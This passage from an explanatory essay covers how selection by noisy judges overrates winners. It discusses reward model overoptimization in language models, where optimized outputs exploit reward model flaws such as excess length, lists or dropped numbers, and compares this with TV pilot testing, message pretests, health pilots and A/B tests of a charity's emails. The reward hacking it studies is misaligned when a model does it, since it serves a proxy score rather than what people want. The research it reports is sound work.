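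This contest is a round robin followed by best-of-n, much like the charity's. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward is like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, the situation κ(*n*) describes.

The law implies that results improve very slowly as votes are added. Doubling √(ln *M*) takes *M*⁴ comparisons, so an organiser who starts with a thousand would need a trillion. The law also implies that *K* should grow in step with ln *M*. Since *K* is close to ln *n* − 1 for large *n*, the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The charity can't use the law to calculate how many candidates to use, because the answer depends on *p* and other constants that nobody knows for a real contest.

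To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(ln *M*), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the predicted curve when random noise had changed a third of the labels. A curve based on √*M* explained 80.3%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. The results therefore clearly show that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for √(ln *M*) over ln *M*. The larger proxies favoured √(ln *M*) more clearly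 without label noise.

The gold model was also used to find the number of candidates that gave the peak. An organiser who doesn't know the winners' true quality can't do this, and may stop too early or go past the peak.

### Why the gain levels off or falls

If each candidate's error is an independent normal draw, the inflation formula applies, and a fixed share of the winner's lead reflects true quality, whatever the size of the lead. Gao and colleagues point out that true quality must then always rise with the proxy score, so adding candidates still helps, but by less and less.

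A reward model is also limited by the amount of information in its training data. Suppose the votes show only which of 50 opening lines readers like best. Once the candidates include that opening, the reward model can only choose at random among the paragraphs that use it, and adding more candidates brings no further gain. This is the limit set by *M* in the law of Aouad and colleagues.

The gain falls only if high rewards are a sign of something harmful. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better. Strong selection then finds answers longer than any in the training data, for which that is false.

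The table compares three invented reward models for the charity. The first has independent, normally distributed errors and a reliability of 0.5. The second is the same, except that one paragraph in 1,000 has a quirk that is unrelated to quality but produces an enormous reward. The third scores paragraphs only by length. A paragraph whose length is *x* standard deviations above average has a quality of 10*x* − 3*x*² points, so some extra length helps and too much hurts. Each entry is the winner's true gain, in points, over a random candidate.

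| Candidates | Normal errors | Rare huge errors | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 64 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 0 | −3 |

With up to 16 candidates, the three reward models look about equally useful. The length model then produces almost exactly the curve Gao and colleagues found, because the longest paragraph's *x* grows roughly in proportion to *d*, and the penalty for excess length grows with its square.

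The second column shows that chance errors can also ruin the choice if some of them are extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar result for reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence from the original model. When extreme errors are very rare (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. When they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some models can earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails.

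*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward. Each output's error enters the formula as $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the penalty on divergence, so weakening the penalty magnifies the largest errors most.

### Using several reward models

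If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should help. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the five rewards: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance, in their best setting).

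Suppose five models give one paragraph rewards of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give another paragraph 1.5. The first has the higher average (2 against 1.5). But its lowest reward is −2 and its penalized average is 0, so the second paragraph is chosen under the other two methods.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the judge and reversed 25% of its labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. With up to 12,500 candidates, quality did not decline when candidates were selected by the lowest reward or the penalized average. It did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. Without label noise, the groups' final choices were up to about 30% better than a single reward model's by the gold model's scores, and with noise they were up to about 75% better.

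Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with reward models trained on human votes. They trained 25 reward models of each size, starting from five language models they had built separately. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. When five reward models built on different language models chose summaries by their average score, those summaries beat unselected ones 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for five built on the same language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same votes, so these rates may be too high, but a separate language model also favoured the groups' choices over those of single models.

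The groups failed when all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning with a group of five, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training data. Summaries became twice as long. When the goal was factual accuracy, they instead became short and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summary less useful. All five members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

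Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as the number of reward models grows, the result of optimizing their average score approaches the result of optimizing the average score across all such models. If that overall average is wrong, adding more models only brings the result closer to the same wrong answer. Five reward models trained on the office raters' votes would all learn the office's preferences, even if their other errors were independent.

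### Penalizing unusual candidates

Reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike those in their training data, so another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal calculations on typical answers. The network's predictions are less accurate on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

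They tested it on questions with known answers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

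The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which the researchers had trained the small network. On the other two datasets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that the reward model's scores were a poor basis for choosing answers there.

Typical answers to a mathematics problem are often correct, but a typical fundraising paragraph may be dull. If the best paragraph is good because it is unlike the others, this penalty would count against it. The charity would have to test the method on its own paragraphs before relying on it.

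### Limiting the number of candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing selection before quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, uses the true rewards of some outputs to search for the point at which further selection stops helping.

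In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) give theoretical support for this approach. They measure success by how often the chosen output beats a random one. If the reward model usually ranks typical pairs correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* does as well as any method could. With too many candidates, best-of-n can still favour outputs that the reward model overrates. They also propose a version that limits how far the choice can move towards unlikely outputs, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as *n* grows.

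The charity can look for the peak with a fresh panel. Suppose it has 50 fundraising appeals to write. For each, the reward model picks the best of 16 paragraphs and the best of 1,000, and one new reader from the mailing list scores both. With the error variance used throughout, the average difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the reward model's errors are normal, the best of 1,000 should be about 11 points better than the best of 16. With the rare huge errors, it should be about 4 points worse, and with the length model about 7 points worse. The test can separate the useful reward model from the two harmful ones, but it can't reliably tell the harmful ones apart.

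Another option is to collect new votes on the outputs that the reward model now ranks highest and retrain it on those votes. If the model has begun to favour overlong paragraphs, raters can correct it. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the final quality, assuming α and β stay the same after each retraining. The improvement comes entirely from reducing the decline, and retraining does not remove the part of the proxy's lead that is ordinary chance error.

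### Real and simulated judges

Most of the evidence on overoptimization comes from experiments in which a model or an answer key took the place of human judges.

| Study | Source of the training votes | Judge of the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | People |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold model | The same gold model |
| Coste and colleagues | Gold model, with some labels reversed | The same gold model |
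| Eisenstein and colleagues | People, for chatbot answers and general summaries | Other models |
| Aouad and colleagues | Gold model | The same gold model |
| Yu and colleagues | Existing reward models | Correct answers |

Direct evidence from human judges therefore supports the finding that quality rises and then falls, but not the formulas for the shape of that curve or for the value of extra votes. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. The evidence that the remedies work also comes from automatic judges, although the gold models used by Gao and by Coste were trained on human votes.

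A gold model stands in for a single rater whose standards never change. The gap between proxy and gold scores therefore includes the proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, but not disagreement between raters or pool bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also leaves out cases in which labelers choose an output that only appears to be what they want. A reward model trained on the votes of three office workers has all three of these additional sources of error, so the gold-model experiments probably understate how misleading its scores can be.

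### Keeping people for the final choice

The charity can use the reward model to cut 1,000 paragraphs to 16, then have three people who did not supply the training votes pick the winner by scoring those 16. If the reward model has the normal errors from the earlier table, the winner would be about 25 points better than the average paragraph. The paragraph chosen by the reward model alone would be 23 points better than average, and one chosen by three raters from 16 random paragraphs would be 12 points better.

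The panel adds little in this example because the reward model is already good. If the model scores only by length, the panel matters more, but all 16 finalists will be unusually long, so the raters can't choose a shorter one. The organiser should therefore replace a few finalists with randomly drawn paragraphs. If the raters score these as highly as the finalists the model selected, on average over several contests, the reward model isn't helping.

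## Checking whether panel approval predicts success in use

A fresh panel can confirm that readers like the charity's winning paragraph, but the charity needs donations, and readers may like the paragraph without giving. Television networks, health campaigns and researchers who develop health programmes all run early tests, and some have compared the results with what happened later. An early test can mislead because it had too few raters, the raters differed from the audience, or they answered the wrong question.

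In the earlier example of office raters, the first two causes together cut the winner's lead from 25 points in the contest to 7 with readers from the mailing list. The lead may shrink again when readers have to decide whether to give money, and more ratings of the same kind would not reveal this further drop.

The cost of a wrong question depends on ρ, the correlation across candidates between true quality and success in use. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected advantage in use is

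$$\rho\,\kappa(n)\sqrt{r}$$

The unit is the standard deviation of success among the candidates. For 16 candidates and the charity's usual variances, the formula gives:

| Correlation between quality and success | 3 raters | 12 raters | Unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.77 |

Three raters answering a question that correlates with success at 0.5 choose better than any number of raters answering one that correlates at 0.25. An organiser who doubts the question should therefore improve it before recruiting more raters.

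### How networks test television pilots

A pilot is a sample episode that helps a network decide whether to order a series. In the early 1980s one typically cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Brooks (1983), in *Getting It On*, describes how NBC tested pilots when Brooks directed its program research. For *The A-Team*, about 400 people recruited at random from greater Los Angeles sat in a theatre and turned a knob at their seats right when they liked what they saw and left when they didn't. NBC usually preferred to show a pilot on an unused cable channel in several parts of the country, where subscribers could watch at home under fairly normal conditions, and then contact them for their opinions of the show, its story and its actors.

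The Christian Science Monitor's *Before TV shows air, they have to survive ... The Lab* describes a later test in a 48-seat theatre. The testing company recruited people from within 50 miles of North Hollywood and paid them $50 to $75. Viewers had a dial with five settings for how much they liked the show and a button to press when they would have changed the channel. In a demonstration for television critics, more than two thirds of the women pressed the button in the first two minutes of an unaired pilot about undercover volleyball players, while most of the men watched to the end.

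*Uses and Misuses of Program Research* (Brooks, 1991) reports a study at one television network in which pilots that tested strongly were more than twice as likely to succeed as those that tested moderately. Moderate pilots succeeded more often than weak ones. In most seasons, about a quarter of new programmes succeeded. By 1991 Brooks was head of research at another network, USA.

A scheduler who worked at NBC and Fox remembered the tests less favourably, saying that many pilots that tested well failed, though none that the test audience rejected ever succeeded. An NBC executive told Lisotta (2005), in *WB Returning to Testing Pad*, that hits tend to fall in the middle and upper-middle range of the scores. The WB, a smaller network, stopped using test results in its scheduling in 2004, partly because so many shows that tested well had failed, and resumed a year later under new management.

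These accounts are compatible, as an invented set of 100 new series illustrates:

| Pilot test | Series | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Moderate | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| Weak | 30 | 4 | 13% |

A strong test more than doubles the chance of success here, but half of the pilots with strong tests fail, and 15 of the 25 successes come from the other two groups. A network would do better with this test than without it, but would still often misjudge individual shows.

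### Shows that never aired and pilots that changed

Only series that air have ratings. Nobody can know whether the pilots that networks shelved after a bad test would have failed, so the scheduler's claim about rejected pilots is largely untestable. Networks air some pilots that tested badly because they have slots to fill, and others because executives see promise that the test missed. If the executives judge well, the pilots they pick do better than other badly tested pilots would have done, which makes the test look less accurate than it is. If networks also give the best time slots to the pilots that tested best, that has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from a record of aired shows how large either distortion is.

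The charity has the same gap in its records if it sends only winning paragraphs. It learns how much the winners raise, but not whether the losers would have raised more.

Networks also change pilots after testing them, so a famous hit that tested badly may differ from the version the test audience saw. According to Brooks, the test audience for *Hill Street Blues*, an influential police series of the 1980s, said it wouldn't watch but liked several characters, and the producers made significant changes to the characters and story before the premiere. *Wheel of Fortune* also tested poorly, but Brooks recalls that the network had tested two game shows and broadcast a version that combined the strongest parts of both. The head of the testing company told the Monitor that *All in the Family* did badly too, and that its producers then made the central marriage warmer. In such cases the test was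 a poor forecast of how the finished series would do because the producers used the results to change the show.

*Roseanne* is a better counterexample. Its producer, Tom Werner, told the Monitor that it tested badly but aired relatively unchanged because of the influence he had gained from *The Cosby Show*. Executives also often cite *Seinfeld*, which did not test particularly well at first. Preston Beckman, who ran program planning at Fox, told Lisotta that shows very different from what viewers expect generally test badly. That would be a systematic fault in the test, but a few stories cannot establish it, especially since people are more likely to retell stories about hits that tested badly than about flops that did.

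### Why a large test audience can still be wrong

Having too few viewers on the panel can't explain most of the failures. If television viewers' scores varied as much as those of the charity's raters, the average score from 400 people would have a standard error of about 0.9 points out of 100, compared with 2.5 points for 48 people and 10 points for three.

However, a pilot is a sample of only one episode. It often costs more than later episodes and may have a different director. Some pilots are devoted to setting up a situation that will not recur. Beckman said that executives should ask what the tenth episode would be like.

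How well a panel predicts success also depends on what it is asked. Brooks considers "How likely would you be to watch this show?" a poor predictor on its own, because the real decision depends on what else is on. A test should therefore offer a choice between the new show and a named competitor. It should also ask separately about the characters, the story and the setting, because in Brooks's experience the appeal of the characters was the best guide to whether a series would last.

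Even a good question can mislead if the network looks only at the average answer. An ABC executive told Lisotta that *Home Improvement*, a successful comedy, had average scores overall because some groups of men liked it very much and some groups of women disliked it. If everybody rates one show 60, while 30% of viewers rate another 95 and the rest rate it 40, the second show has the lower average, 56.5. But if people watch only shows they would rate above 80, only the second has an audience. Fundraising is similar, because if 2% of recipients donate, it matters little how much the other 98% enjoyed the email. The charity should therefore look at how many readers give a paragraph a very high score, as well as at its average.

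### Asking people whether a message is persuasive

Designers of health campaigns often ask members of the audience how persuasive each draft message is, then use the one with the highest rating. Daniel O'Keefe's 2018 review examined this practice using 35 studies that had measured both perceived persuasiveness and actual effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of 151 pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. The average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

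If the pairs were independent, the 58% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because pairs from the same study share messages and raters, so the review is consistent with ratings helping a little or not at all. The benchmark is also noisy, because when two messages have almost the same effect, the worse one will often appear better in an experiment. This pulls the success rate of any pretest towards 50%.

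Supporters of these ratings have cited a larger number. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. But O'Keefe argued in a later essay that this correlation compares people, whereas a pretest has to compare messages. In the invented example below, three people read paragraph A and three others read paragraph B. Each person rates how persuasive their paragraph is and then donates.

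| Reader | A: rating | A: donation | B: rating | B: donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 40 | $2 | 35 | $4 |
| Moderately interested | 60 | $6 | 55 | $8 |
| Keen | 80 | $10 | 75 | $12 |
| Average | 60 | $6 | 55 | $8 |

Across the six people, ratings and donations correlate at 0.90 because keen supporters rate everything higher and give more. Yet paragraph A gets better ratings, while paragraph B raises more money. The correlation would be the same even if neither paragraph had influenced anyone.

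In six studies that followed people over time, ratings of anti-smoking messages correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and at 0.20 with attempts to quit or success in quitting. Smokers' existing plans to quit could explain at least part of these correlations. Several studies have found that smokers who already plan to quit rate anti-smoking advertisements as more effective than other smokers do. These smokers are also more likely to quit later, whichever advertisement they saw.

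The two figures would be fairly close if they did measure the same thing. When ratings and effects are normally distributed and correlate at ρ across messages, the higher-rated message of a random pair is the more effective one with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.41 between messages would mean choosing correctly 63% of the time, and choosing correctly 58% of the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

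Joseph Cappella replied to the 2018 review that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke argued that the real-world success of public health campaigns supports using the measure to plan them. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues provided newer evidence in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (2024). They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch vaping-prevention advertisements or control videos over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit and left viewers less susceptible to vaping at the last.

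*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites this trial as evidence against the critics. The trial compared messages by randomly assigning people to them, so existing plans to vape cannot explain the difference between the groups. But it compared one set of advertisements with control videos, which is a single, easy comparison. Viewers who can tell an anti-vaping advertisement from a control video may not be able to tell which of two anti-vaping advertisements works better, and a contest among 16 similar paragraphs requires that harder judgment.

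The trial gives more useful guidance on what to ask. Ma and colleagues distinguished ratings of a message's likely effect on behaviour from ratings of how well it would hold attention and make people think. In their statistical analysis, the ratings of likely effect accounted for all of the advertisements' effect on susceptibility, while the ratings of attention and thought accounted for only a small part. This suggests asking the charity's readers whether a paragraph makes them want to give, rather than whether it is well written.

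Scores also depend on who the raters are and how the question is worded. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness*, 195 people rated messages that recommended screening for colorectal cancer. Those under 50, who were not the intended audience, gave lower ratings. Ratings were higher when the question referred to people more abstractly. Such shifts don't change which message is chosen if they affect every message equally, but they make the scores useless for forecasting how many people will respond.

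### Measuring a change in the reader

A pretest can also compare messages without asking people's opinions of them. The organiser randomly divides people into groups, shows each group a different message, and asks everyone about the subject itself, for example how likely they are to donate this month. Comparing the groups' average answers shows how the messages' effects differ. Keen supporters are about equally common in every group, so they don't distort the comparison.

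Using intentions to choose between messages works only if a message that changes intentions more also changes behaviour more. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions seem to be a reasonable substitute for donations when donations are too rare or too slow to count.

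An experiment in which each person reads only one paragraph needs a larger sample, because differences between people no longer cancel out. If answers to the question about donating have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points requires two groups of 1,100 people each. A panel of three is too small to detect such a difference, but the charity could use it to reduce 16 paragraphs to two or three and then compare those by experiment.

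### Health programmes that worked in a pilot

Researchers who develop health programmes usually run a small pilot study before a full trial. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, found 39 childhood obesity programmes with both a published pilot and a published full trial. For each programme, they looked for features of the pilot that the full trial lacked and compared the programme's effect in the two studies, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

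| What differed in the pilot | Programmes | Change in effect from pilot to full trial |
|---|---|---|
| More expert people delivered it | 19 of 39 | −0.33 |
| Staff had more support | 13 of 39 | −0.35 |
| It was shorter | 15 of 39 | −0.34 |
| It used less reliable measures | 4 of 39 | −0.36 |
| Its participants were unlike the intended audience | 3 of 39 | −0.07 |

The counts include some programmes that kept the experts or extra support in the full trial. In one pair of studies, a researcher with specialist training taught the pilot lessons and ordinary classroom teachers taught them in the full trial. Where experts delivered both the pilot and the full trial, the effect hardly changed (−0.02). The small change for participants unlike the audience is based on three programmes, too few to conclude that the choice of participants is harmless.

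Researchers did not assign these features at random, and small pilots had them more often. Of the 19 programmes with unusually expert delivery, 16 had pilots with at most 100 participants. Some of the decline may therefore come from small samples.

A later review, *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?* (von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues, 2024), makes that more likely. It repeated the comparison for programmes on tobacco, alcohol, violence and sexually transmitted infections, with 47 pairs of studies in the main analysis. When the pilot had one of the features and the full trial did not, the effect fell by 0.38 on average. But it also fell by 0.24 when the pilot had none of them, and full trials of those programmes kept only 33% to 49% of the pilot's effect.

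Selection alone could cause a loss of that size. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.2, a pilot has 25 people in each of two groups, and researchers run a full trial only if the pilot's result exceeds 0.2. The pilots that lead to full trials would then show an average effect of 0.43, while the full trials would average 0.2, or 47% of that. Some selection of this kind is likely because researchers need promising results to win funding for a full trial, although the review did not measure it.

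The lesson from the obesity programmes for panel contests is to test a text under the conditions in which people will read it. Paid raters read a fundraising paragraph to the end on a clean page, while a subscriber sees it in a crowded inbox, below a subject line, and may stop after one sentence. A paragraph that builds slowly to a moving last line could therefore win the contest but raise little money when it is emailed.

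### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The closest evidence on generated text comes from research proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, took ideas for experiments on language models that expert reviewers had scored in an earlier study. People wrote some of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the others. The system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament before any person reviewed them (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

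Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, with four or five reviewers per paper, without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the experiments.

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
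|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly more. It is less clear whether they ended up worse. The final differences were significant on most measures when Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent, but on none when they counted each of the 43 ideas once. The second method is more appropriate because reviews of the same paper all reflect the quality of the same idea and how well the researcher carried it out.

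Luck in selection cannot explain the decline, because the first reviewers' scores were not used to choose which ideas the researchers carried out. An unrepresentative panel is also an unlikely explanation, because both groups of reviewers came from similar populations and used similar guidelines. The researchers did not distort the ideas much either, making about three changes to each, nearly always to details of the experiment. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation because it was too expensive, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

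The most likely explanation is that the two groups of reviewers judged different things. The first group saw no results and often assumed the method would work. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." The second group could see whether the method had beaten the alternatives, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first group rarely mentioned.

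The early scores were also poor at identifying the best ideas within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, the margins of error are wide enough that both results are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Still, the human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed, while the correlations for those measures were between −0.08 and 0.21, so a panel can be right about the average and tell the organiser little about which candidate to pick.

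All the ideas were about new ways to prompt language models, and newer AI systems may propose better ones. Although the final scores were for finished work, they were still reviewers' opinions and did not measure whether anyone later used the results.

These tests are expensive. Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, about $2,700 per idea before computing costs and reviews. The charity can send two versions of an email for almost nothing, so it has less reason to rely on opinions.

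### Testing the winner against a randomly chosen candidate

The charity could test its winning paragraph as follows:

1. Before the contest, it decides what counts as success, for example the share of recipients who donate within seven days. It also records the total amount, but a few large gifts can dominate that figure.
2. After the contest, it fixes the winning text. If the trustees edit the paragraph, the test should use the edited version, because that is what the charity will send.
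3. It draws one of the other 15 paragraphs with a random number generator.
4. It randomly divides the mailing list in two and sends each half one of the paragraphs, at the same time and with the same subject line.
5. It counts the donations on the planned date and reports the difference with its margin of error, whatever the result.

The random paragraph represents what the charity would have sent without a contest, so the difference between its results and the winner's measures how much the panel's choice helped. The runner-up would be a poor comparison because the panel liked it nearly as much as the winner, and the worst paragraph would exaggerate the contest's benefit. If the charity is also deciding whether to replace its current email, it should send that email to a third group.

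A single test needs a long mailing list. If 2% of recipients normally donate and the winner raises this to 2.4%, the charity needs about 21,000 recipients per paragraph for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it counts clicks on the donation link instead, and the winner raises those from 10% to 12%, about 3,800 per paragraph are enough. Kohavi and colleagues made the same compromise in their website tests. But clicks, like panel approval, are a substitute for donations, and a paragraph that makes people curious may get more clicks without raising more money. The charity should therefore check whether the versions of its past emails that got more clicks also raised more.

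A charity with 5,000 subscribers can combine several tests to find out whether its contests are worth running. In one test with 2,500 people per paragraph, the difference in donation rates has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, as large as the improvement. Averaging ten tests reduces the standard error to 0.13 points, which is usually enough to detect an average improvement of 0.4 points.

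If the winners do no better than the random paragraphs, the charity can find out why by asking a few dozen subscribers to rate both texts for each contest. If subscribers don't prefer the winners, the panels are too small or too unlike the mailing list. If they clearly prefer the winners but don't give more, the charity is asking the panels the wrong question. It could then ask the next panels which paragraph makes them more likely to donate, and test those winners in the same way.
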